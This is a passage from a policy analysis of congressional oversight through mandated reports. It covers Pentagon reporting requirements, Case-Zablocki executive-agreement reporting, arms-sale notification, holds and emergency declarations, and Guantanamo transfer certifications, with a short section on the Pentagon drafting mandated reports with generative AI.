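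The Congressional Research Service's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2020) used a different method to count reporting requirements across the whole government. Its staff searched the laws Congress passed in 2017 and 2018 for words about reports near words about Congress, read each result, and identified 3,359 requirements. Four laws, two of them NDAAs, contained more than half. The search missed requirements that appeared only in committee reports, and the Service knew of no method that would find every requirement.

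### What do the reports cost, and how many are late?

Since February 2011 the Pentagon has had to print an estimated cost on the front cover of each report. The estimate leaves out the work of finding the requirement in a law, assigning it to an office and tracking it, having the rest of the department review the draft, and delivering the report. The officials who run the estimating tool warned GAO against using it to calculate an overall cost, and GAO gave no total.

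GAO gave no lateness rate either. The Pentagon's legislative affairs office, which manages the process, did not track timeliness consistently, and its officials said interest in the figures varied with the leadership's priorities. The tracking system could also list a report as late after Congress had received it, because staff would not close an entry without a copy of the transmittal letter.

About two-thirds of the active requirements had no specific due date because they depend on some other event. The duty to report a waiver under section 1061 is of this type. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress may find it hard to know when to expect such a report, or whether it is late.

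GAO's findings give some reason to expect delays. The legislative affairs office took three to six months to identify new requirements and assign them to the right part of the department. At that pace, the staff who compile the yearly list of autonomous weapons might not get formal word of a December change in the law until spring. Other offices searched the laws themselves to avoid the delay, often finishing in days or weeks. They also disputed some assignments. One office thought more than 90% were correct, but another said it typically contested a quarter to a half of those it received.

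The armed services committees have since begun sending the Pentagon spreadsheets of their requirements, which GAO expected to cut this delay significantly. However, GAO (2025) found that the Pentagon's average time to comment on GAO's draft reports rose by about 23% between December 2022 and November 2024. This is only a rough guide to how promptly the Pentagon delivers mandated reports, since commenting on an audit is a different task.

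### Agreements that Congress may never have seen

In 1969 Congress set up a subcommittee on American security commitments abroad. It discovered military assistance and base agreements that the executive had made without telling Congress. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 then required the Secretary of State to send Congress the text of every international agreement other than a treaty within 60 days after it entered into force. These "executive agreements" have made up well over 90% of American international agreements since the late 1930s. Like the autonomy mandates, the Act required notice after the event and gave Congress no vote.

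Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith (2020), in *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements*, tested whether the State Department complied by examining the one-page cover memos it attaches to each agreement it reports. They requested the memos under the Freedom of Information Act, sued, and obtained 5,689 of them, dated January 1989 to January 2017, in a settlement. The department certified that these were all its memos for unclassified agreements. With a team of students, the researchers spent almost two years coding the memos and comparing them with three databases of agreements. They also interviewed more than a dozen current and former government lawyers.

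If the set of memos was complete, Congress had probably not received the agreements that lacked one. HeinOnline, a commercial database, held the text of 2,027 such agreements. To estimate how many did not need reporting, the authors examined a random sample of 92. They found that 20% were treaties, 9% were nonbinding and 2% only carried out an earlier agreement. Perhaps another 20% were too minor to count, though the authors had little confidence in that figure. They concluded that the department should have reported "well over a thousand" of the agreements for which it had produced no memo. Excluding all four groups, even the uncertain 20%, leaves slightly under a thousand of the HeinOnline agreements.

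Clerical errors explain part of the gap. Hathaway and colleagues found no memo for the agreement that kept close to 10,000 American troops in Afghanistan after 2014, but they learned that officials had misfiled it. Another agreement, on the F/A-18 fighter, had gone to Congress with the wrong memo. Congress may therefore have received more than the records show. The researchers leave open whether the department failed to report agreements for decades or wrongly certified that it had produced all its memos. About 17% of defense agreements had no memo, compared with 29% of all agreements and 49% of those on law enforcement.

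The evidence on lateness is firmer, because much of it comes from the government's own records.

| Period | Reported late | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 132 of 520 (25%) | State Department, for the president |
| 1981 | 99 of 368 (27%) | The president's report to Congress |
| 1993–1999 | 13.5% | Congressional Research Service |
| 2006–2013 | About 40% | Hathaway and colleagues, from State Department notes |
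| October 2023–March 2025 | 90 of 311 (29%) | GAO, under a different deadline |

Complaints about the executive's reporting predate these figures. GAO found weaknesses in the system in 1976. Its 1978 report, *Reporting of U.S. International Agreements by Executive Agencies Has Improved*, credited clearer rules and better controls for the improvement, but a quarter of that year's agreements were still late. In 2004 a House committee learned that the department had failed to send more than 600 agreements dating back to 1997. Congress has twice barred spending on agreements that missed the deadline, each time for a few years.

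Most of the lawyers whom Hathaway and colleagues interviewed blamed overwork for the reporting failures. At one point in the early 2000s, the State Department's treaty office had only two attorneys. Other departments were slow to hand over agreements they had signed, and the Pentagon accounted for 142 of the 643 late agreements from 2006 to 2013. One attorney discovered that the treaty office had sent Congress no classified agreements for at least a couple of years. The lawyers generally believed that nobody had withheld anything deliberately. Their account calls for some caution because many of them were describing their own office, but the treaty office's staffing and chaotic files support it.

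### What did the 2022 reform change?

Congress strengthened the Act in the NDAA for FY2023. Since September 2023 the State Department has had to report every month, both after officials sign an agreement and after it takes effect. It must describe the legal authority for each agreement in detail and publish most of them within 120 days. The duty now extends to nonbinding documents that could significantly affect foreign policy. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part III)* cites the researchers' findings as background to the change. Congress had received the cover memos for decades, but it was outside researchers, with a lawsuit and a team of students, who showed what was missing.

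Bradley (2024), in *Transparency of International Agreements Under the Revised Case-Zablocki Act*, saw "substantial improvements" after six months, though he wanted further changes. The first official audit, GAO's *International Commitments* (2026), was less favorable. Of the 311 agreements and nonbinding documents that the department reported between October 2023 and March 2025, 90 were late at one or both stages, by an average of more than two monthly reports. Congress learned of one agreement about five months after officials concluded it. GAO also estimated that the department had published only 53% of the material on time.

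The 29% in the table may not be an improvement on the earlier 40%, because under the new law a single agreement can miss two deadlines, one of which now runs from the date of signature. GAO also examined only unclassified agreements that the State Department had reported, and did not look for missing ones.

Missing agreements would be hard to find. Each month the department asks other agencies for their nonbinding documents but tells them to reply only if they have something to report, so it can't tell from silence whether an agency forgot or had nothing to send. GAO recommended asking agencies to confirm periodically that they had sent everything, but the department refused, calling the idea unreasonable. The waiver notices for autonomous weapons have the same weakness, since the absence of a notice could mean either that no waiver was issued or that one went unreported.

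The reform also left out many Pentagon documents. It exempts nonbinding documents that officials conclude under military or intelligence authorities, according to the Cato Institute. The same three professors say the Pentagon identified more than 6,000 nonbinding agreements in response to their lawsuit.

### Stock paragraphs and unread files

A report can arrive on time and still contain little that a committee can use. Hathaway and colleagues checked the laws cited in the cover memos as authority for each agreement. Analysts had cited one statute 571 times, although it describes the duties of the Secretary of State and gives no power to make agreements. They had often cited the whole 285-page Foreign Assistance Act. Until 2014, lawyers rarely reviewed the memos, and one lawyer who had worked on international agreements for decades had not seen a memo for most of that time.

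The 2022 law was meant to fix this by requiring citations to specific legal authority. GAO found that the State Department had used one standard paragraph about the president's constitutional powers for nonbinding documents. The form that agencies filled in had no question about legal authority, so the department had nothing more specific to send. The department generally cited particular laws for binding agreements. A long-standing internal procedure requires agencies to identify their legal authority before they negotiate or sign those agreements, so the department can copy that information into its report.

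This suggests a report will be about as good as the records officials kept while making the decision. That is a problem for waiver notices, because officials who waive the senior review also skip the paperwork it should generate. The required "rationale" may then have few records to support it.

According to the interviews, a courier took the memos to the foreign affairs committees in Congress, where staff scanned the unclassified ones and circulated them. Classified reports went to a secure facility, and committee lawyers had to make special arrangements to see them. Everyone who had handled the reports agreed that there was no time to review them carefully, and nobody had checked whether a cited law supported an agreement. "Our scarcest resource is time," one said, adding that staff relied on think tanks and advocates to flag problems. But the State Department's public database contained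 only 31% of the unclassified agreements the department had reported to Congress, so outsiders often could not read them.

Sections 1061 and 1066 both allow classified annexes. Armed services staff handle classified material more routinely than most congressional staff, so they may give an annex more attention than the foreign affairs committees gave classified agreements. But the outsiders on whom busy staff depend still won't be able to read it.

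When an agreement was new in some important way, State Department lawyers sometimes phoned their counterparts on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee before any report existed to ask whether it raised concerns. This gave the Senate's staff a chance to influence an agreement that the law let them see only afterwards. The practice depended on personal relationships, though, and several interviewees said it broke down during the first Trump administration.

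### Reports drafted by AI

In June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, cited the drafting of mandated reports as a success for generative AI, according to Ars Technica's *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026). He described loading the relevant papers into the department's AI system and having it draft a report in five hours that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. TechRadar's *‘Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can'* adds that he considered such reports repetitive and thought only a handful of people read them.

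The system became widely available in December 2025, and by June 2026 about 1.5 million people in a workforce of about 3.5 million had used it, according to AI Directory. It also reports that officials did not describe how they check the drafts for errors.

Faster drafting should help an understaffed office meet its deadlines. But GAO found that the Pentagon spent months working out who should write a report. Faster drafting does not shorten that step, and it may not shorten the department's review of the draft. Michael's figures were an illustration from an official promoting the system, not a measured average.

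Having to write down the reasons for a waiver may restrain officials, but an AI system can produce a fluent rationale from the file in minutes, after the decision. If officials sign it with little thought, the committees receive a better-written notice, but the duty does much less to restrain the department. Someone also has to check each weapon and date in the yearly lists, and an AI system working from incomplete files may leave out a weapon without anyone noticing.

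AI could also help the reports' recipients by comparing this year's report with last year's and flagging changes. Committee staff with no time to read hundreds of reports would probably gain more from that than the Pentagon gains from faster drafting.

### Would fewer reports be better?

The reporting work that Michael calls a waste of time probably takes a small share of the department's labor. If each of the 1,429 new requirements from fiscal year 2020 took 200 hours, they would take 285,800 hours in all, or about 137 people working full time for a year, out of a workforce of 3.5 million. This rough estimate leaves out recurring reports from earlier years and the time that other offices spend on reviews, and some studies take far more than 200 hours, but the share would still be small if the total were ten times higher.

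The reports may still be a heavy burden on the people who write them. Probably only a few specialists know enough about autonomous weapons to do so, and they are likely to be the same people who review the weapons. The State Department's treaty office shows the risk of having a small staff both advise on decisions and report them.

Congress has tried several times to cut the number of reports it requires. A 1995 law phased out many of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Reexamination of Agency Reporting* (2012) describes a process, created by a 2010 law, in which agencies ask committees which reports are still useful and the White House can propose dropping the rest. Congress can also set an end date for a reporting requirement, as it did with the yearly report on autonomous weapons, which expires in 2029. Supporters of a report must then argue for renewing it, or it will lapse.

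But agencies can gain when a report disappears. From 1978 the president had to tell Congress each year which executive agreements were late and why, until the 1995 law ended that report in 2000. The share of late agreements, which had fallen to 13.5% in the 1990s, was about 40% from 2006 to 2013. Short staffing alone could explain the rise. Still, losing the yearly report made the department's delays harder to see, which benefited officials whether or not they wanted it. Hathaway and colleagues had to calculate the later rate from an abandoned government website.

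The Congressional Research Service observes that when members of Congress disagree about giving the executive some authority, they may compromise by granting it and requiring reports on its use. If Congress later drops the report to save staff time, the executive keeps the authority without the condition, much as it did when the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto.

### Can the public find the reports?

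Mandated reports have historically been hard to find, according to the Law Library of Congress (2024). The Congressional Record notes when one arrives, but usually describes its subject only in general terms. Committee staff told GAO that even they had no easy way to find reports the Pentagon had already delivered, most of them on paper.

The Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act was meant to solve this. It requires agencies to send many, but not all, of their reports to the Government Publishing Office (GPO), which puts them online (Congressional Research Service, *Proposed Changes to Statutory Process for Reexamination of Congressional Reporting Requirements*). In its guidance, GPO (2024) tells agencies to submit a report at least 30 days after Congress first receives it, with details such as the law that requires it, how often it is due and who receives it. Readers can search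 GovInfo's portal by topic or by the committee that received a report. If the Act covers the yearly report on autonomous weapons, outsiders could read the unclassified part without waiting for a committee to release it.

Pentagon officials told GAO they have reservations about publishing so much in one place, because someone could combine information from several individually harmless reports into something sensitive. This would be fairly easy with the autonomy lists. Comparing two years' lists would show which weapons had moved from "under review" to "approved", which is useful to a foreign military and also to anyone trying to judge how strict the reviews are.

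The portal is less useful for finding reports that agencies never wrote. In 2024 Congress was considering bills that would make agencies publicly identify their recurring reports, but the bills referred to reports an agency had "submitted". The Congressional Research Service warned that this wording might exclude reporting requirements that agencies had not met. Identifying missing reports would require a list of every report agencies owe, and Congress does not have one.

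## What has fifty years of arms-sale notification achieved?

Congress has much stronger procedural powers over foreign arms sales than the autonomy mandates give it. For large sales, section 36 of the Arms Export Control Act requires the executive to notify Congress and wait before completing the deal, and it gives Congress a special procedure for voting against the sale. Congress passed the first version in 1974. Congress has never blocked a sale with this procedure, but presidents have dropped weapons from a sale or accepted conditions to get it through. Most of this influence came from bargaining, either in private before the formal notice or in public around a close vote. Recent administrations have become more willing to skip the bargaining.

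### How a sale gets through Congress

Suppose Kuwait wants to buy $60 million of American missiles. Before taking any formal step, the State Department describes the sale in confidence to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026) explains that this informal review begins 20 to 40 days before the formal notice, depending on the weapon and the buyer. Members can ask questions or object. An objection from a senior member works as an informal hold, which is a request not to proceed. The executive honors these holds by custom, and the department generally doesn't send the formal notice until the member lifts the hold.

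No statute requires this review. The custom dates to a February 1976 letter in which a Pentagon general promised Senator Hubert Humphrey early, classified notice of large sales. The State Department gave the review its present form in 2012.

The formal notice identifies the buyer, the weapons and the price, and justifies the sale given the sensitivity of the technology. It is unclassified, except for details whose release would clearly harm national security. For a sale between governments, the committees can also ask for a statement addressing up to sixteen further points, including whether the sale would contribute to an arms race or make a conflict more likely. The president does not have to certify that the sale meets any condition, although the statute calls the notice a "certification".

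Kuwait's missiles need a formal notice because they cost more than $14 million, the lower threshold that applies to a class of important weapons called major defense equipment. The administration must then wait 30 days before making a formal offer. The wait would be 15 days if Japan were buying the same missiles.

| Buyer | Wait | Major defense equipment | Other arms and services | Construction | Firearms |
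|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO and its members, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel, New Zealand | 15 days | $25 million | $100 million | $300 million | $1 million |
| Everyone else | 30 days | $14 million | $50 million | $200 million | $1 million |

The construction thresholds apply only to sales between governments, and the firearms threshold only to direct sales by American companies to foreign buyers, which require an export license.

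During the wait, members can introduce a joint resolution of disapproval. If the Foreign Relations Committee doesn't act on it within ten days (five for government sales to the closest allies), any senator who supports the resolution can force a vote on taking it from the committee. House members have no such right, so the House committee can block a resolution by ignoring it. The waiting period continues during recesses, so a 15-day wait can start and finish while members are at home.

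After the waiting period, the administration can conclude the sale. Congress can still block it by ordinary legislation until the buyer receives the weapons, but by then the United States may be liable for breaking a contract, and the buyer will be angrier than if Congress had blocked the sale earlier.

The president can also avoid the wait by stating that an emergency requires an immediate sale in the interests of national security. Congress still receives the notice, which must explain the emergency in detail, but Section 36 does not define an emergency.

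### Have the thresholds changed?

The U.S. Code's *Reports and certifications to Congress on military exports*, in a version last checked on 11 November 2026, still contains the $14 million and $50 million thresholds from 1981 and the higher thresholds for allies from a law for fiscal year 2003.

The administration has tried to raise the notification thresholds. In April 2025 the president's order *Reforming Foreign Defense Sales to Improve Speed and Accountability* (White House, 2025) directed the Secretaries of State and Defense to propose new thresholds to Congress. According to Shetty's *House Committee Strengthens AUKUS, Weakens Arms Oversight* (2025), their letter asked to raise the $25 million threshold for NATO allies to at least $55 million. In July the House Foreign Affairs Committee went further and approved, on a party-line vote of 27 to 23, a bill that would raise the $25 million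 threshold to $105 million and the $14 million threshold to $30 million. LegiList's *Streamlining Foreign Military Sales Act of 2025* (2025) records no action on the bill since.

The defense industry argues that the thresholds should follow inflation. According to Transparency International U.S.'s *New House Bill Would Increase Risks of U.S. Arms Sales*, a House task force complained in 2024 that Congress had taken too long over a small number of sales because the thresholds hadn't kept up with inflation since 2003. Adjusting for inflation is reasonable, since a fixed threshold covers smaller and smaller sales as prices rise. But $25 million in 2003 is worth very roughly $45 million now, less than half of what the bill proposes for allies. For other buyers, the bill raises the threshold by less than inflation would justify, because $14 million in 1981 would be about $50 million today.

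Congress can also narrow the notification requirement without changing the dollar thresholds. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY26 NDAA Executive Summary* describes a provision that ends notification for items covered by an export-license exemption under AUKUS, the defense partnership with Australia and Britain.

### The record of votes

Under the 1974 law, Congress could block a sale with a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass and the president does not sign. The Supreme Court's 1983 ruling against the legislative veto made that power unusable. In February 1986, Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. The totals below are added up from the Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2024), which lists resolutions of both kinds up to November 2024.

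| | Concurrent resolutions | Joint resolutions |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 171 | 127 |
| Passed at least one chamber | 1 | 26 |
| Passed both chambers | 0 | 6 |
| Vetoed | Not possible | 5 |
| Vetoes overridden | Not possible | 0 |
| Became law | Not possible | 1 |

Of the 127 joint resolutions, 87 never had a recorded floor vote in either chamber, and the Senate disposed of another 14 on procedural motions.

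The Senate has twice come one vote short of overriding a president's veto on an arms deal. It voted 66–34 to override Ronald Reagan in 1986 on a missile sale to Saudi Arabia, and by the same margin to override George H. W. Bush in 1989 on the FS-X, a fighter that American and Japanese companies were to develop together. One more vote would have sent each measure to the House, which had opposed the Saudi sale by 356 to 62 and so would very probably have blocked it.

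The resolution that became law restricted a large arms sale to Jordan. The Senate passed it 97–1 in October 1985, and the House agreed by voice vote. Reagan postponed the sale until at least early 1986, and it never went through. The Congressional Research Service still says that Congress has never successfully blocked a sale with a joint resolution, presumably because this one imposed only a delay. That is correct about the law's terms, but a delay with so much Senate support was evidently enough to stop the sale.

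The totals are a poor measure of how hard Congress has tried. Senators introduced 61 of the 171 concurrent resolutions on one day, 7 September 1976, and House members introduced five resolutions against one Saudi sale that same month. The 22 joint resolutions of June 2019 all responded to a single announcement. No member introduced a resolution between October 1992 and July 2006. Committees may have been settling their objections in private during those years, or members may have liked the sales, or they may have given up on a procedure that had failed in 1986 and 1989.

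Senator Bernie Sanders has used the procedure heavily since 2024 to oppose weapons for Israel. Legis1 counts more than a dozen resolutions he introduced or co-sponsored after February 2025. None of his 2024 resolutions won more than 19 votes. In July 2025, 27 Democrats voted with him, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Senate again fails to block weapons to Israel*. In April 2026 the Senate refused to take up resolutions against sales of bulldozers (40–59) and 1,000-pound bombs (36–63), according to Roll Call's *Sanders’ effort to block arms sales to Israel falls short in Senate* (2026). Support for such resolutions has doubled in under two years but is still well short of a majority, let alone two-thirds.

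Giroti (2026), in *Made in the U.S.A*, argues that congressional input is worth having regardless of its effect on a particular sale, because Americans want a say in how the country uses its power. Forced votes provide that say by putting every senator on record. But this benefit is separate from restraint, since a sale can go ahead unchanged even after a thorough debate.

### Terms that changed under pressure

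The best evidence that notice can alter a decision comes from sales that went through. In 1981 Reagan wanted to sell Saudi Arabia five AWACS, radar planes that track other aircraft over long distances, along with missiles and refueling planes. House members had introduced resolutions against the AWACS by April, and on 14 October the House voted 301–111 to object. This was before the Supreme Court's ruling, so a simple majority in the Senate would have blocked the sale. Reagan gave Congress a series of written commitments, and on 28 October the Senate resolution failed 48–52, a result that three switched votes would have reversed.

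In 1985 Congress passed a law forbidding delivery of the aircraft until the president certified that his 1981 commitments had been met. In this case the notice and waiting period gave opponents time to organize, the threat of defeat led the president to make the commitments, and the 1985 law made them enforceable.

In April 1986, with the veto now available to him, Reagan proposed selling Saudi Arabia 1,700 Sidewinder missiles, 100 Harpoons, and 200 launchers and 600 reloads for the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile. The Senate voted against the sale 73–22, a large enough margin to override a veto. Reagan vetoed the resolution on 21 May and wrote to the Senate majority leader, Robert Dole, the same day that he would leave out the Stingers. On 5 June, 34 senators voted to sustain the veto, exactly the number he needed, and the Sidewinders and Harpoons went to Saudi Arabia.

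Reagan's decision to drop the Stingers is about as clear a case of changed policy as this subject offers, though there is a small doubt about how much he gave up. A president who expects a fight can ask for more than he wants and then concede the surplus, and the letter to Dole would look the same. The votes at least make clear why he dropped the weapon when he did. He was 12 senators short, and he gained their votes afterward.

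Opponents can also lose the vote on a sale and still stop it. In March 2016 the Senate voted 71–24 to set aside a resolution against selling eight F-16 fighters to Pakistan. But members also objected to subsidizing the purchase with American military aid. By May the State Department was telling Pakistan to use its own money, and the offer expired when Pakistan did not accept it in time. Anyone who looked only at the roll call would conclude that Congress had approved the sale. The objection to the subsidy mattered more than the resolution because the executive couldn't spend the aid money over the committees' resistance as easily as it could ignore a failed resolution.

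### Holds that stay out of sight

Most bargaining is supposed to happen during the informal review. The Stimson Center's *Eroding What's Left of Congressional Arms Transfer Oversight* describes holds as one of the few practical tools Congress has in arms sales. Holds leave little public record because the review is confidential, partly to spare the buyer a public quarrel. Outsiders mostly learn of a hold when a member announces it or somebody leaks it.

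In June 2017 Bob Corker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, announced by letter that he would stop clearing sales to the Gulf states while several of them were in a dispute with Qatar. Enos and Stohl note that the letter came soon after President Trump had visited Saudi Arabia and praised the Gulf governments. Steptoe's *Power of the Pen* pointed out that the executive would normally respect such a refusal, though no law obliged it to. Corker lifted the hold in February 2018. The dispute lasted until 2021, so he had delayed sales without getting the settlement he wanted.

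The hold on Turkey lasted longer and had more effect. JNS's *Congress has secretly blocked US arms sales to Turkey for years* relays a Defense News report that Representative Eliot Engel, a Democrat, had refused to approve sales since mid-2018. Senator Jim Risch, the Republican who succeeded Corker as chairman, had done the same since Turkey took delivery of a Russian air-defense system in July 2019. A congressional source said no sale proceeds until the chair and the senior minority member of both committees agree. Early in 2024, soon after Turkey ratified Sweden's membership of NATO, the administration notified Congress of a large sale of fighter jets. The Senate then refused, by 13–79, to take up a resolution against the sale.

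The committees had nearly frozen arms sales to Turkey, a NATO ally. Until the leak, however, an outside observer would have found almost no votes against Turkey and might have concluded that the committees were neglecting the matter.

Holds by a lone member of the minority party have been less effective. Senator Robert Menendez, then the senior Democrat on Foreign Relations, objected in June 2018 to selling precision-guided bombs to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Eleven months later the administration used the emergency exception to bypass him. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on House Foreign Affairs, held up sales to Israel, including one that had been in informal review since October 2024. The State Department sent the formal notices anyway in February 2025, as JNS's *Administration acts to arm Israel* reported. Later that year the department also overrode his hold on sales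 to the Emirates.

These few cases suggest that a hold is strong when the president's own party supports it. A plausible reason is that chairs from the president's party can retaliate by delaying nominations or bills the administration wants, while a minority member has much less leverage. But a handful of publicized holds is a poor sample because it overrepresents long, bitter ones and provides little evidence about cases where a staff member raised a concern by phone and the department quietly removed an item.

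A proper study would need each sale as first proposed to the committees, every objection, and the sale as the department finally notified it. The Congressional Research Service counts resolutions, which capture none of this and also miss sales that officials never proposed because they expected objections. In its description of the review process, the Service judges that strong opposition has affected the timing and composition of some sales and "may have dissuaded" presidents from proposing others. The first claim rests on known cases such as the Stingers, while the second is plausible but cannot be quantified.

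Delay is also a doubtful measure of Congress's influence. Colby Goodman of Transparency International U.S. told Shetty that holdups come largely from within the executive branch. A sale that took two years may therefore have spent most of that time waiting at the Pentagon.

### Ways round the system

On 24 May 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared an emergency and notified Congress of 22 pending sales to Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Jordan, worth about $8 billion. The sales included bombs of the type Menendez had been holding up and an agreement to make parts for them in Saudi Arabia. The declaration ended both the hold and the waiting period.

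Congress responded about as forcefully as it ever has. Seven senators from both parties introduced a resolution against each sale, and on 20 June the Senate passed all 22. The House passed three of them in July. Trump vetoed those three, and on 29 July the closest override attempt got 46 votes to 41, short of the two-thirds needed. The Congressional Research Service records no concession like the one Reagan made over the Stingers. Trump had no need to bargain, because he never faced more than 53 opposing senators, while Reagan had faced 73.

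The State Department's inspector general reviewed the episode in August 2020 and found that Pompeo had followed the required procedure, but did not judge whether an emergency had existed. The inspector general also criticized the department for not fully assessing the risk that the weapons would kill civilians.

The same review found that since January 2017 the department had approved 4,221 transfers to Saudi Arabia and the Emirates that fell below the thresholds for notifying Congress. They were worth about $11.2 billion in all, more than the 22 emergency sales that caused the uproar. The average was under $3 million, so most were probably ordinary small orders, and the count doesn't show that anyone split a large sale to avoid notice. But because the thresholds apply to each sale separately, small sales can add up to a large total without Congress having to be notified. The Stimson Center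 warns that higher thresholds would encourage splitting. A bill that Representative Warren Davidson introduced in May 2025 would raise most of the thresholds but also require the inspector general to report on attempts to evade them, according to Congress.wiki (2025).

Emergency declarations for arms sales used to be rare. Before 2019, administrations had made them for sales to Israel, Kuwait, North Yemen and Saudi Arabia. The Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Arms Sales to the Middle East* examines three of these in detail. Secretary of State Antony Blinken used the emergency exception once for Ukraine in 2022, twice for Israel in December 2023 and twice more for Ukraine in 2024. His successor, Marco Rubio, used it for Israel in February 2025 and again on 6 March 2026. On 19 March 2026, the State Department sent six emergency notices, four for the United Arab Emirates and one each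 for Jordan and Kuwait.

Some of these emergency declarations are easier to defend than others. Ukraine had been invaded. In March 2026 the United States and Israel were at war with Iran, and several of the Gulf sales were for air defense. The February 2025 declaration is harder to defend. It covered bulldozers as well as bombs, and the Senate appears to have voted on the same bulldozers in April 2026, almost fourteen months after Rubio had told Congress that the sale had to be immediate. Sanders evidently thought the sale could still be stopped, since a vote to stop it would be pointless after delivery.

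An emergency declaration weakens oversight more than overriding a hold does. When the State Department ignored Meeks's hold in February 2025, Congress still had the formal waiting period to object. An emergency declaration removes that period. Stimson Center's *Emergency Declaration for Arms Transfers to Israel* adds that it also shortens the time for public debate, which matters because senators have changed their votes on Israel partly under pressure from voters.

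None of these methods requires breaking the law. The hold is a courtesy, the statute sets the thresholds, and the president decides what counts as an emergency. The custom of respecting holds survived for more than thirty years after Congress lost the concurrent resolution that originally backed it, presumably because administrations of both parties thought the committees' goodwill was worth the delay. Such a custom can weaken quickly once one administration ignores it and faces few consequences.

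### What carries over to autonomous weapons

Reagan could offer to drop the Stingers because the United States still had them. By the time the committees receive a waiver notice for an autonomous weapon, troops may already be using it. Members can still press the Pentagon to end the waiver early or refuse a second one, but they can no longer bargain over the original decision. Even the arms-sale emergency exception is stricter on this point, because the president must send the notice and justification before making the formal offer.

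Congress and the administration can also bargain over the parts of an arms sale. A sale has a buyer, a price and a list of items, and the administration can remove one item and keep the rest. A waiver for a particular drone is somewhat similar, since officials could limit it to one unit or to six months. A revision of Directive 3000.09 is much less similar, because it changes the rules for every future weapon, has no price, and may depend on a phrase whose effect nobody can predict. Congress might bargain over the phrase, but only if it saw a draft, and the briefing that section 251 requires comes after the change.

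The dollar thresholds are crude, but they let an auditor count the sales that fall below them. The inspector general could add up 4,221 small sales because each had a recorded value. No comparable number separates an autonomous weapon from a semi-autonomous one, so an auditor looking for weapons kept off the autonomy lists would have to reopen and argue over each classification.

Foreign arms sales attract outsiders who will raise an alarm. The notice is public, the buyer is usually well known, and organized groups support or oppose arming Israel or Saudi Arabia. Few voters have an opinion on whether an underwater drone should have gone through senior review, and the notice may be partly classified. The pressure that raised Sanders's support from 19 votes to 40 would therefore be hard to reproduce for autonomous weapons.

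The autonomy mandates have one advantage over arms-sale notification, which is that their notices go to the committees that write the Pentagon's budget and its annual policy law. Arms-sale notices go to the foreign affairs committees, whose main formal power is to advance a resolution that the president can veto. The Pakistani F-16 case suggests that control of money can succeed where a resolution fails, and the defense committees have a great deal of that control. They could make informal holds on autonomy waivers customary if the Pentagon notified them early enough. The arms-sale custom began with one general's letter, though at a time when Congress could still block a sale without the president's consent.

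Section 36 also covers upgrades made after Congress is notified, an issue the autonomy laws leave to the Pentagon. If a weapon becomes more capable between the notice and its delivery, the president must explain the upgrade to the foreign affairs committees at least 45 days before delivery. The duty lasts for ten years after the original notice, and a sufficiently expensive upgrade counts as a new sale, with a new waiting period. New software can change a weapon's autonomy just as much. If the Pentagon decides such a change doesn't need another review, no law requires it to tell Congress.

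Some weapons will fall under both regimes. In 2020 the administration notified Congress of a plan to sell armed MQ-9B drones to the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate voted 50–46 not to take up a resolution against it. If an American company wants to export an autonomous weapon in a sale above the thresholds, the administration will likewise have to notify Congress and wait before issuing the license. The defense committees may therefore learn about an autonomous weapon sooner and in more detail when the United States sells it to a foreign army than when its own army uses it.

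## Does the executive wait when the law says report first?

The arms sales statute lets an administration skip the waiting period by declaring an emergency. Other laws require the executive to report first and have no emergency exception. Presidents have obeyed some of these laws and ignored others, in cases involving prisoner transfers from Guantanamo Bay, the 2020 withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, and cuts to American forces in Europe and South Korea. In the two clear breaches, officials made the statements Congress required and skipped only the waiting period.

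### Guantanamo transfers

In July 2009 the government conceded that it could no longer hold Mohammed Jawad, an Afghan prisoner at the American naval base at Guantanamo Bay. But its lawyers asked a judge to let it keep him for another 22 days so that it could comply with a reporting law. Five weeks earlier, Congress had barred the Pentagon from spending money on a transfer until 15 days after it sent written notice and a risk assessment. Jawad's lawyer objected to the delay, but the judge agreed to it.

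Congress made transfers harder in the NDAA for FY2011, which became law in January 2011. The Secretary of Defense had to certify, at least 30 days before sending a prisoner abroad, that the receiving country met several conditions. One was that it had agreed to take effective steps to stop him from threatening the United States. Congress kept similar restrictions for two more years, then loosened them in December 2013 through section 1035 of the FY2014 NDAA. The Secretary could then approve a transfer by determining either that the prisoner was no longer a threat, or that precautions would "substantially mitigate the risk" of a return to terrorism and the transfer served national security. He still had to give 30 days' notice. In November 2015 Congress tightened the rules again and restored the certification requirement.

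The official counts weren't taken on the dates when the rules changed, so most of the periods below cover time under two sets of rules. The figures come from ODNI (2012), the office that coordinates American intelligence agencies, from Roll Call's *Officials Release Latest Guantanamo Recidivism Numbers* (2015), and from Human Rights First's *Facts About the Transfer of Guantanamo Detainees*.

| Period | Transfers | Per year | Rules in force |
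|---|---|---|---|
| January 2002 to 21 January 2009 | 532 | About 76 | None of these |
| 22 January 2009 to 29 December 2011 | 67 | About 23 | 15-day notice from mid-2009, certification from January 2011 |
| 30 December 2011 to 15 July 2015 | 54 | About 15 | Certification for two years, then the looser rule |
| 16 July 2015 to 20 January 2017 | 76 | About 50 | Looser rule for four months, then certification again |

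Some of this evidence fits the idea that certification slowed transfers. The transfer rate was lowest in the period that included two of the rule's first three years, and the Congressional Research Service's *Wartime Detention Provisions in Recent Defense Authorization Legislation* notes that the Obama administration increased transfers after Congress gave it more flexibility.

But the rate had dropped before certification began. Even if all 67 transfers in Obama's first three years came before January 2011, the rate was only about 34 a year, less than half the earlier pace. The prisoners who were easiest to send home had already left. Many of those who remained came from Yemen, and in January 2010 Obama suspended transfers there after a man trained in Yemen tried to blow up an airliner. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *The State's Collective Punishment of Yemeni Prisoners* lists Yemenis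 whom the government had approved for transfer but was still holding in September 2012.

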